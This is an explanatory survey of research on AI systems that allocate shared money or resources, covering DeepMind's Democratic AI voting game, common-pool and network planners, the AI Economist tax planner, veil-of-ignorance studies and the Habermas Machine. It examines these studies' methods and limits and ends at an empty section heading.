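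Of the 736 people who then played under both rules, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on rational players had learned to give most of the money to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. With equal endowments, the two rules performed almost identically, and the one trained on human behaviour got 47.9% of the votes. Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial, but their evidence is only against one model of selfishness, in which players never look beyond the current round. A better model of self-interest might have predicted that the rich player would stop contributing.

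Koster and colleagues also tested the learned rule against human referees. They recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees practised on virtual players and learned after each game how many votes they had received. The referees then divided the fund for groups of real players with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. To keep speed from affecting the votes, the researchers delayed the learned rule's decisions to roughly match human response times.

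Players preferred the learned rule in 62.4% of votes, according to the journal article. (The preprint gives 63.3%, and the counts in the published chart, 138 of 219, come to 63.0%.) The human referees responded less to what people gave than the rule did. They were reluctant to leave a rich player with a very small share, and they did too little for poor players who gave most of what they had.

Koster and colleagues consider the referees strong opponents because they could remember earlier rounds and had lifelong experience of fair and unfair treatment. But each referee had played only three full practice games and a short refresher before the real games, while the learned rule had trained on more than five million simulated games. The result shows that a rule trained on simulated votes can beat people given an hour's instruction. Referees with weeks of practice, or a committee that could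 discuss its decisions, might have done better.

### Majority tyranny

All of these contests measured popularity, and in the unequal settings three of the four voters were poor, so a rule could win even if the rich player opposed it. The chart in the article shows rich and poor players' votes separately. The table combines the four unequal settings, except in the last row, where all groups had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4.

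| Rival | Rich players who chose the learned rule | Poorer players who chose the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 68 of 153 (44%) | 329 of 459 (72%) |
| Payment by contribution | 32 of 147 (22%) | 339 of 441 (77%) |
| Payment by share of endowment | 192 of 343 (56%) | 519 of 1,029 (50%) |
| Rule trained on rational players | 104 of 147 (71%) | 246 of 441 (56%) |
| Human referees | 25 of 56 (45%) | 113 of 163 (69%) |

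When players voted between the learned rule and payment by contribution, more than three-quarters of the poorer players chose the learned rule and more than three-quarters of the rich players rejected it. Someone who believes people are entitled to the return on their own money could fairly say that the poorer majority voted to give itself part of the rich minority's returns.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour "the many at the expense of the few". They argue that the problem is less serious in this game because they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. For other uses, they suggest, but did not test, adding protections for minorities to the training goal, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities.

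The contest with the rule trained on rational players is somewhat reassuring, because a rule meant to serve only the poor majority lost, even among the poorer players. But the rich player was protected by having coins to withhold, and a poor minority would have far fewer. Suppose three players have 10 coins each, the fourth has 2, and all of them give everything, so the fund grows to 51.2 coins. Paying players in proportion to their contributions would return 16 coins to each rich player and 3.2 to the poor one. A rule that paid the poor player nothing would give the rich players about 17.1 each and could win three votes out of four. If the poor player stopped giving in protest, the rich players would still get 16 each. Some of Koster and colleagues' pilot groups had endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, but none of the contests they report had a poor minority.

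*LLM Economist* (2025) reports this kind of outcome in a simulation where language models play workers who elect one of themselves to set taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In another simulated society, elections improved on a fixed tax schedule because the workers wanted different things. No real people took part, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how common it is.

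### What the votes measured

The voters had money at stake, so even a unanimous vote would not prove that a rule is fair. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave them individually better off. Both answers predicted votes, but the one about personal gain was a much stronger predictor. Koster and colleagues describe the voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

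The voting formula used in training assumes even more selfishness, since it counts only the voter's own payouts. It also favours poor players, even apart from the effect of majority rule. One extra coin raises the score R by 0.5 for a player with an endowment of 2 but by only 0.1 for a player with 10, so the same coin does more to win a poor player's vote. People's actual votes partly support the formula. Payout relative to endowment was the only one of three measures that predicted votes in the contests against all four automated rivals, but payout in coins was the more reliable predictor in two of them. A formula that gave more weight to coins might have produced a rule that redistributed less.

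Votes would be better evidence of fairness if they came from spectators with nothing to gain, or from players who did not yet know their endowments (a version of the veil of ignorance). In this experiment, players learned their endowments at the start and kept them throughout.

Chance decided who got 10 coins, which probably made redistribution more popular, judging by Cappelen's experiments on effort and luck. If the rich player had earned the extra coins in a quiz, payment by contribution might have won more votes, perhaps even from the poorer players. The experiment also made equal sharing the default, because players practised under it and the screen later showed each referee's decision as a change to an equal split. Koster and colleagues say that people still preferred the learned rule in control experiments with extra rounds of payment by contribution.

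All the participants were people in the United Kingdom and the United States who had signed up for paid online tasks. They played for 20 to 30 minutes and earned at most £8. The sample of several thousand people was large for an experiment of this kind, but not necessarily representative. Ideas of fairness vary between countries, so a rule trained on one country's votes may lose a vote in another. The same method could produce a separate rule for each population, but researchers would have to collect new data each time.

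### Who chooses the rivals

If a rule wins every vote, that shows only that it was the best of the rules people could choose from. Koster and colleagues chose the opponent for training and the hand-made rules for the final tests, and maximin was not among them. Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, said that the AI discovered its policies "only" by learning to maximize human votes (University of Exeter, 2022), which is true of the training signal but leaves out the researchers' choice of alternatives. In the preprint, the researchers present this choice as a safeguard because it leaves people in control of the competition.

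In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for the same game in elections against copies of itself, rather than against a chosen opponent. They collected new human data seven times, from 1,656 people in all. Each group played twice under an identical rule and voted for the game it preferred, so the votes reflected chance differences in how the two games had gone. A second network learned to predict the votes from everything that happened in a game, including what the other players received, so its predictions could reflect motives other than personal gain.

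New participants preferred the resulting rule to a baseline that had done well in earlier work. As training went on, the rule punished low contributions and rewarded high ones more sharply. This suggests that the sanction in the earlier rule was not just a result of the opponent Koster and colleagues had picked. The final test still had to use a baseline that the researchers chose.

Other restrictions come from the game itself. The fund resets every round, so a bad decision does no lasting damage, unlike in the later experiments, where a planner manages a resource that can run out. Players also could not talk, propose their own rules or leave the group.

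### Is it democracy?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They regard the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. It needs leaders who can make strategic decisions and organizations that speak for different groups. In deliberative theories, citizens also argue with one another and may change their minds, which a method that adds up existing preferences doesn't allow. Sætra and colleagues fear that loosely using the word "democratic" will make rule by experts look democratic and increase the power of the companies that own the data and computers.

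Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They propose the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. They also leave open whether people would trust a rule once they knew an AI had designed it, because the players in their experiments did not know who or what the referees were.

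This reply addresses the fear that machines will take over decisions, but not the complaint about the word. A legislature given the learned rule would know that groups of strangers had preferred it after ten rounds of play, but not why, or whether the rich players could have persuaded the others to choose differently. Sætra and colleagues would rather developers explored how AI could help people understand one another and deliberate.

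## Can an AI planner keep people contributing to a shared resource?

The fund in the Democratic AI game started over every round, but what people take from a pasture or fishery this year reduces what they can share next year. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested a planner on a fund that could run out.

The fund, or pool, starts with 200 coins and can never hold more. In each round, the planner offers some of the coins to each of four players. Players keep part of their offer as income and return the rest, which grows by 40% on its way back:

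new pool = min(200, old pool − coins offered + 1.4 × coins returned)

In the usual common-pool game, people take as much as they like, but here the planner sets a limit for each player, like a fishing quota.

If the planner hands out the whole pool, the next pool is 1.4 times what the players return, so they have to return at least 1/1.4 of the coins, or about 71%, to sustain it. If they return only 60% of the first 200 coins, those 120 coins grow to 168, and the pool keeps shrinking by 16% a round. Together, the players keep 80 coins in the first round but only about 500 over 40 rounds. If they returned 71%, they would keep about 57 coins every round, or nearly 2,300 in all.

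### Equal shares and private accounts

Under equal allocation, each player gets a quarter of the pool, no matter how much they returned. A returned coin adds 1.4 coins to the pool, but the player who returned it gets only 0.35 in the next round. The other 1.05 go to the other three players, who may keep them. Free riders receive the same offers as everyone else, so returns tend to fall until the pool is empty.

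Proportional allocation divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the last round. Each returned coin brings its owner 1.4 coins as long as the pool stays below its ceiling, so the common pool works like four private accounts. This removes the incentive to free ride, but it also means nobody helps a player who falls behind. Someone whose offer has shrunk to 5 coins can get back to 50 only by keeping nothing for seven or eight rounds. Someone who returns nothing even once gets an offer of zero, has nothing to return, and stays out for the rest of the game. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. They compare it to cutting unemployment benefits, which may harm people's health and make it harder for them to find work again.

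### Forty rounds with real players

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played online for 40 rounds, without knowing the number in advance. Forty groups played under equal allocation, 40 under proportional allocation, 40 under an even mixture of the two, and 40 under a learned planner. To build the planner, Koster and colleagues trained virtual players to imitate the players in 537 earlier games, then used reinforcement learning to find allocations that raised the virtual players' total earnings.

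| Rule | Gini coefficient of income | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

Groups under the learned planner had the largest surplus, which Koster and colleagues put at about 150% above that of proportional allocation, the best of the three hand-made rules. Equal and mixed allocation had low Gini coefficients because most of their pools ran dry, which left everyone with a similarly small income.

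The table gives two figures for the learned planner because the article is ambiguous about how many games lasted with all four players. It reports that 65% of the games lasted with at least one player, and that "55% of these were with all four players". The quoted phrase literally means 55% of 26 games, or about 36% of all 40, which is only slightly more than under the mixed rule. But neither 14 nor 15 games out of 26 rounds to 55%, while 22 out of 40 is exactly 55%, so the figure may refer to all the games. The planner's advantage over the mixed rule is clearer in the surplus than in how many people it kept in the game, since the average number of players receiving coins was not reliably higher.

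Simulations with virtual players predicted these results closely. In longer simulated games, the virtual players kept the pool going for an average of 271 rounds under the learned planner, 105 under proportional allocation and 32 under equal allocation. But the standard deviation for the learned planner was 251 rounds, so many of its games still ended early.

### Generous when the pool is full

The learned planner shared coins more equally when the pool was large. To check whether the pool's size caused this, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues gave the planner false figures for it in games with virtual players (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, preprint, 2024). The planner's offers became more equal when the figure was too high, and about as unequal as under proportional allocation when it was 90% too low.

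The ceiling helps explain why this works. Suppose the pool is full, Dan returns nothing, and the other three players return 90% of what they get. They need only 159 of the 200 coins to fill the pool again, because 159 × 0.9 × 1.4 is about 200. The pool can't grow past 200, so the planner can give Dan the other 41 coins without making the next pool smaller.

Suppose the pool is down to 40 coins, and two players return 90% while two return 40%. With equal shares, 26 coins come back and the pool shrinks to 36.4. If the planner offers everything to the two reliable players, 36 coins come back and the pool grows to 50.4. At that rate, the pool is full again after seven rounds.

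The planner excluded players who kept too much, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a fairly generous offer. Koster and colleagues liken this to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that punishes defection but soon returns to cooperation. Players who are excluded permanently, as under proportional allocation, have no chance to improve.

They also found that the planner's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. They interpret this as a sign that generous offers coaxed people into contributing. But some of that relationship is unavoidable, since players can't return more coins than they receive.

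### A rule that players could read

Neural networks are hard to explain to the people they affect, so Koster and colleagues wrote a short formula that imitates the planner's main habit. It mixes equal and proportional allocation according to the size of the pool:

offer = w × (pool/4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's share of the last returns)

w = (pool/200)²²

They chose an exponent of 22 because it gave virtual players the largest surplus. An exponent this high makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

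| Pool | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 74.9 |

A lower exponent would readmit players sooner, but their offers would be too small for them to contribute usefully. Players could return only whole coins, so anyone offered less than one coin could return nothing.

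In the second experiment, the formula and the learned planner both produced a larger surplus than proportional allocation. Their surpluses did not differ reliably from each other, but the formula gave the most equal incomes. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on 990 games and compared it with the formula in a third experiment, using 80 groups for each. The retrained planner produced a larger surplus than the formula, but the formula again left incomes more equal.

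Players rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. However, the researchers had told these players that everyone would receive some when there was plenty in the pool, and that more would go to those who had returned the most when there was little. They told players under the learned planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The formula's popularity may therefore come partly from the explanation. Each group also rated only the system it had played under, whereas voters in the Democratic AI experiments had tried both rules they compared.

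A fourth experiment tested whether the benefits would fade as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. The surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under proportional allocation, even though players were told in the instructions that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer.

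All the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and Koster and colleagues collected no data on their age or gender. They warn that the same principles may fail in more complex, realistic settings. So far, evidence from groups larger than four comes from simulation. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) gave each member of a network a pool shared with their neighbours, so well-connected members belonged to many pools. Equal allocation again ended in collapse. Proportional allocation kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, while a learned planner reached nearly full cooperation with a coefficient of about 0.3.

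Oin and colleagues also reduced their planner to simpler rules that protect members with few connections from poverty, reward contributions by those with a moderate number, and redistribute what would otherwise pile up with the best connected. But the simulated members switched strategies according to a fixed formula based on payoffs. Real people may respond differently, as they did to the Democratic AI rule trained on "rational" players.

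### Deciding who deals with whom

A planner can also influence cooperation without redistributing money, by suggesting who should interact with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played a game on a network. In each of 15 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 0.05 units of money per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1 units. The planner then recommended making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse.

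Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. The table shows where they ended.

| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Fixed network, no recommendations | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Cooperators grouped together | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

Earlier researchers tried to separate cooperators from defectors, expecting this to protect the cooperators and give the defectors a reason to change. In this comparison, the planner first suggested breaking links between cooperators and defectors, then linking cooperators to one another.

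The learned planner also linked cooperators whenever it could, but it was more conciliatory towards defectors. It recommended breaking almost every link between two defectors, but often recommended linking defectors with cooperators, especially early on. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. Most defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Cooperators made up almost 97% of the well-connected core.

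Defecting remained profitable. Suppose Ana cooperates and eight of her ten neighbours do too. She receives 0.8 and pays 0.5, leaving 0.3. Dan defects while all four of his neighbours cooperate, so he earns 0.4. He would earn only 0.2 if he cooperated. In the experiment, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators under the learned planner, yet cooperation rose. This counts against the hypothesis that a system must keep free riders from earning more than contributors. The result fits better with the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and colleagues found in Zurich, since a defector surrounded by cooperators sees that nearly everyone else is contributing. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part, but they did not test players' motives.

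The researchers also tested whether the planner's strategy could be simplified. An "encouragement" planner made recommendations based only on players' latest choices and the round number. Its probability of suggesting that a link between a cooperator and a defector be broken rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. It worked about as well as the neural network. Cooperation fell under two other planners that created dense networks without considering who had cooperated, so having many links was not enough to explain the success.

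The experiments provide weaker evidence that conciliation itself was responsible. Unlike the planner that grouped cooperators, the learned planner also broke up links among defectors, and the two planners produced different numbers of links. A closer comparison would match the planners on both and vary only how often defectors meet cooperators.

### Taxes learned from simulated workers

Both of these projects fitted their simulated players to recorded human choices. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a tax planner alongside simulated workers that learned from scratch to maximise their own reward, which rises with income and falls with labour. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and some earn more per house than others. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten simulated years, then divides the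 revenue equally among the workers.

Training the planner and the workers together is unstable. If the planner starts by setting high taxes at random, the workers may learn that working never pays. Zheng and colleagues therefore first let the workers learn without taxes, then phased taxes in and exposed the workers to many tax rates before the planner began to optimize.

A well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. In a simple economy where workers make one decision each, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula. In the larger simulation with four workers, it beat the formula by 12% on equality multiplied by total income, and by 8% on a utilitarian measure that gave more weight to low earners. The formula assumes that each worker responds to taxes independently. But in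 this simulation, when a tax led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, prices fell and the poorer workers who sold them earned less.

An earlier preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that a learned tax schedule raised equality by 47% compared with having no taxes but lowered total income by 11%, so the product of the two rose by about 31%. It also reports that a similar schedule was competitive with the Saez formula in a test with paid online participants.

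It would be hard to persuade voters to accept these tax schedules. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original study proposed marginal rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% on low incomes. Low earners still gained overall in the simulation because they received an equal share of the revenue. Real governments, though, spend taxes on many other things, and real people do not respond exactly like the simulated workers. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

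### What the objective leaves out

The common-pool planner's only objective was to maximise the players' total income, so it did not favour equal distributions over unequal ones with the same total. Once the pool is full, four players can sustain it by each keeping about 14 coins per round. One player could also sustain it by receiving all 200 coins, keeping 57 and returning the rest. The total income is the same, but the Gini coefficient is 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

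In practice, the planner included more people because a lone player tended, in the preprint's simulations, to return more coins than the pool needed. Some of those coins exceeded the pool's ceiling and were lost, when they could have been someone's income. Greater equality therefore raised total income, up to a point. When Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the training goal, simulated incomes became more equal but the total fell. How much income to give up for more equality is a moral choice that the designers have to make themselves.

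A total also doesn't show how the planner treats players during the game. The learned planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple formula seldom did. Excluding them may have helped the pool, but those players could reasonably object that it was unfair. Even the Gini coefficient barely reflects the problem if later offers make up for the lost income.

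McKee and colleagues trained their planner to increase the players' money and to make good recommendations. Inequality stayed low, but someone who thinks contributors should earn more than free riders would reject the result. A planner designed for that person would have to weigh the higher cooperation rate against rewarding contributors.

The objective also affects which existing policy looks best. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the Saez tax always scored higher than a simplified US federal tax on the utilitarian measure, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality multiplied by total income. Reporting only one of these scores would make a disagreement about values look like a technical result.

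### Playing against the planner

People who understand how a planner works may be able to exploit it. For example, if Dan always keeps everything under the explainable common-pool formula while Ana, Ben and Chloe return 90%, he gets 50 coins from a full pool. The pool then falls to 189, and he gets 13.6 in the next round. The others refill the pool, and the cycle repeats. Dan averages about 32 coins a round and each of the others about 5, although only they return coins to the pool. In reality, they would probably stop returning so much, and the pool might collapse.

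The experiments provide some evidence that people do not quickly learn to do this. Incomes under the formula were fairly equal even though players knew how it worked, and the retrained planner became more successful over three successive games. But players did not have weeks to practise and could not coordinate with friends outside the game. The learned planner would also always respond the same way to the same history, which would help a persistent player work out how to exploit it.

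The network planner has a different weakness. It considers only the latest round's choices, so a player might cooperate just often enough to keep gaining links and defect in between. The other players could refuse to connect with someone who did this, a defence that players in the common-pool game lack.

The high earners among Zheng and colleagues' artificial workers learned to reduce their tax under the planner by shifting income between years. Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 70. The more the high earners shifted income, the more revenue the planner lost. It still raised more revenue than the other systems and scored highest on its objective, partly because it had learned its policy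 while the workers were adapting to it. The workers did not shift income this way under the US-style tax, where higher incomes faced higher rates.

Virtual players that imitate past behaviour cannot reveal tricks that nobody has tried yet. Self-interested learners can discover such tricks, but may not respond to unfairness as real people do. In one attempt to address both problems, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner with simulated players who adapted to its policy. The planner also encouraged contributions from new groups of real people. They caution that learned policies are still not guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour, and that someone could probably train an opponent to disrupt them.

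People could also manipulate the planner through its training data. If participants in a common-pool experiment knew that researchers would train on their choices, and disliked being excluded, they could agree to return nothing for several rounds after every exclusion. Virtual players trained on those games would do the same, and a planner trained on the virtual players would learn to avoid excluding people.

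## How can people who disagree settle on the principle an AI should follow?

Koster, McKee, Zheng and their colleagues decided what their planners would aim for. People who have to live under a planner may want to choose its aim themselves, but they will rarely agree on one. Researchers have tested two ways for a group to reach a common principle. In one, people choose a principle before they know which position they will hold, so they cannot favour themselves. In the other, people write down their opinions, and a language model drafts a statement that all of them might accept.

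### Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would follow maximin, choosing principles that put the worst-off first. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose whatever gave the largest return overall, because this gives the most on average to someone with an equal chance of every position.

Suppose four people will harvest trees in fields that yield 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees, and an AI assistant, which works faster where trees grow densely, can help in two of the fields. If it helps in the two best fields, the harvests become 2, 4, 18 and 20. If it helps in the two worst, they become 6, 8, 10 and 12. A person who doesn't yet know their field would get 11 trees on average in the first case and 9 in the second, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours helping the best fields. But the worst harvest is 2 trees in the first case and 6 in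 the second, so Rawls's reasoning favours helping the worst fields.

Someone can choose to help the worst fields without caring about fairness. A person who cares only about their own harvest, but values every doubling equally, gains as much from going from 2 trees to 4 as from 10 to 20. That person prefers the option with the larger product of the four harvests. The product is 5,760 for helping the worst fields and 2,880 for helping the best, so they would help the worst. Experiments on the veil therefore have to separate concern for others from caution about one's own luck.

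### The harvesting experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, gave this kind of choice to 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a test on the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four with an AI assistant. Each member had their own field, and some fields had denser trees than others. Participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest from their own field, including what the assistant collected there.

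The researchers told each participant that their choice alone would decide the assistant's principle. One option was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew their field when they chose.

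Iason Gabriel, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI rather than to judge individual cases. People can understand and debate a short principle more easily than a large collection of decisions.

| Study | What set it apart | Participants after exclusions | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
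| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live game in which participants moved a figure around a field | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were computer programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No reliable effect (P = 0.21) |

The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it, and the odds ratio compares the odds behind the veil with those in the control group. If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil, and 9.3 would mean about 90%. The 9.3 comes from a small study and has a very wide margin of error. In the two large studies, whose plans the researchers had registered in advance, the odds ratios were between 2 and 3.

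Most participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted. But they had only two principles to choose from, so someone who wanted a decent minimum for everyone and then the largest possible total could not choose that combination. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had found support for such a combination in earlier laboratory experiments. In Gates's hotel experiment, people behind the veil gave nearly equal weight to the total and to the worse-off guest. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that the veil moved people towards doing the most good in total, in dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. The veil therefore seems to remove self-interest from the choice, but it doesn't always lead people to the same principle.

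In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of what each principle would do for each player, but without verbal descriptions the veil had no reliable effect on their choices. Whoever writes the options may therefore influence the result through how they describe them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they start to reason morally. The word "disadvantaged" may also have invited sympathy that a bar chart did not. But a study with 196 people could easily miss an effect as small as those in the two large studies. A single large experiment that gave descriptions to some people and not to others would be a better test.

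### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice in their own words. Raters who did not know whether a participant had been behind the veil then marked which explanations mentioned fairness or equality. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their politics and willingness to take risks.

In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. In every study except the fourth, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious.

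The comparison between fairness and risk is uneven, though, because a person's explanation of a choice is bound to be closely related to that choice, while their answer to a general question about taking risks is a poor guide to any particular decision. Participants also gave their explanations after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have been justifications rather than reasons. Asking people to make a few gambles with the same four harvests, but no other players, would have measured caution more directly.

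The other three players were always bots. Only participants in the fourth study knew this, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. Caution could explain this, because getting a bad field is just as bad when the other players are bots. But those participants also mentioned fairness, which again predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did (about 30% against 9%). They may have applied a familiar rule about sharing without asking who would benefit. An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated caution from fairness more clearly. Her participants gave the worst-off more priority behind the veil when the decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

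### Keeping the choice in a new position

Rawls also thought people would stand by their principles after the veil lifted. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning each participant a new field after the harvest and asking which principle they would choose for another round. The interesting cases are people who had gained from their first choice but would lose from it in the new field.

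In the first three studies, such people were more likely to repeat their choice if they had made it behind the veil, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. The difference came from those who had chosen to help the worst-off. In the second study, 66% of them repeated that choice after the veil, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest total, 29% repeated it after the veil and 33% did in the control group. The fourth and fifth studies found no reliable difference.

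These figures do not show that the veil made anyone more committed. People in the control group who had a poor field and chose to help the worst-off may have been helping themselves, and they had good reason to switch when they moved to a rich field. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason, so more of the people who chose the principle there believed in it from the start. The explanation may not matter to a developer, since a principle that people keep supporting needs fewer revisions. But the extra round was hypothetical, and people may hold on to a principle less firmly when it costs them real money.

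Each participant also chose alone for the whole group, without having to agree with anyone, and some people behind the veil still preferred the largest total. A real group would have to settle that disagreement by voting or talking. Its members would also usually know a good deal about their positions. A hospital's doctors and patients can only imagine not knowing who they are, whereas the participants in these experiments really didn't know their fields.

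### Drafting a consensus with a welfare function

A mediator works with people who know their own interests and already hold opinions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to write statements that a small group would agree with. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Chinchilla then wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function turned these predictions into one score per candidate:

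W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. The score is the average when α = 0 and approaches the Nash function as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest individual score, as under maximin.

With the average as its welfare function, the system produced statements that people liked better than the opinions of the others in their group. The average rating of its statements was higher in 78% of comparisons, and its best statement beat the best human opinion in 65%. To check that the statements were not just agreeable in general, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some people's opinions out. Those people agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about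 the same.

The researchers found no reliable benefit from switching between welfare functions. Statements chosen to please the least satisfied person did not please that person more, and in one comparison the statements chosen for the highest average pleased that person better. Bakker and colleagues think that aiming for the average already helped dissenters so much that the functions picked statements of similar appeal. The candidate statements also all came from one model working from the same opinions. The choice between Harsanyi's principle and Rawls's can still matter in practice when dividing coins between Ana and Ben, because giving one of them more leaves less for the other, while a statement can be reworded to please one person without annoying another.

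One of their published examples shows how a statement can include someone's concerns while rejecting their conclusion. Three people were asked whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Two said the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits, for reasons including pollution and road deaths. The machine wrote that the current limits were appropriate, and recommended stricter enforcement and teaching people how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution.

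### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added voting and a round of criticism. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Discussing one question takes about 15 minutes:

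1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A version of Chinchilla that the researchers had trained on highly rated statements writes 16 candidates.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 so that it has several winners to offer.
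5. The people themselves rank these statements, and the Schulze method selects one.
6. Everyone privately writes a critique of the selected statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

Finally, each person says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

With rankings instead of welfare functions, the machine no longer has to assume that one person's "strongly agree" equals another's, and people have less to gain from exaggerating. The Schulze method also handles near-identical candidates, which can distort a Borda count. This is useful when a single model writes all the candidates.

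The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. People may like a text more simply because they put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them in only some of its statements. People still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

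### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 further groups, the researchers picked one person at random to be the mediator, gave them some training and promised them a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

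That is a modest lead over amateurs, much like the Democratic AI rule's win over briefly trained referees. The journal's one-page summary also reports that people saw the machine's statements as fairer, but the full results are more mixed. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed more important than its margin of victory, because it writes a statement in seconds, while people need several minutes.

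All the main results come from Chinchilla and from data the researchers collected between January and August 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer model at the time of publication, did worse when they gave it only instructions, which suggests that training on people's rankings mattered more than size. The researchers expected a larger model with the same training to do better still.

### How opinions moved

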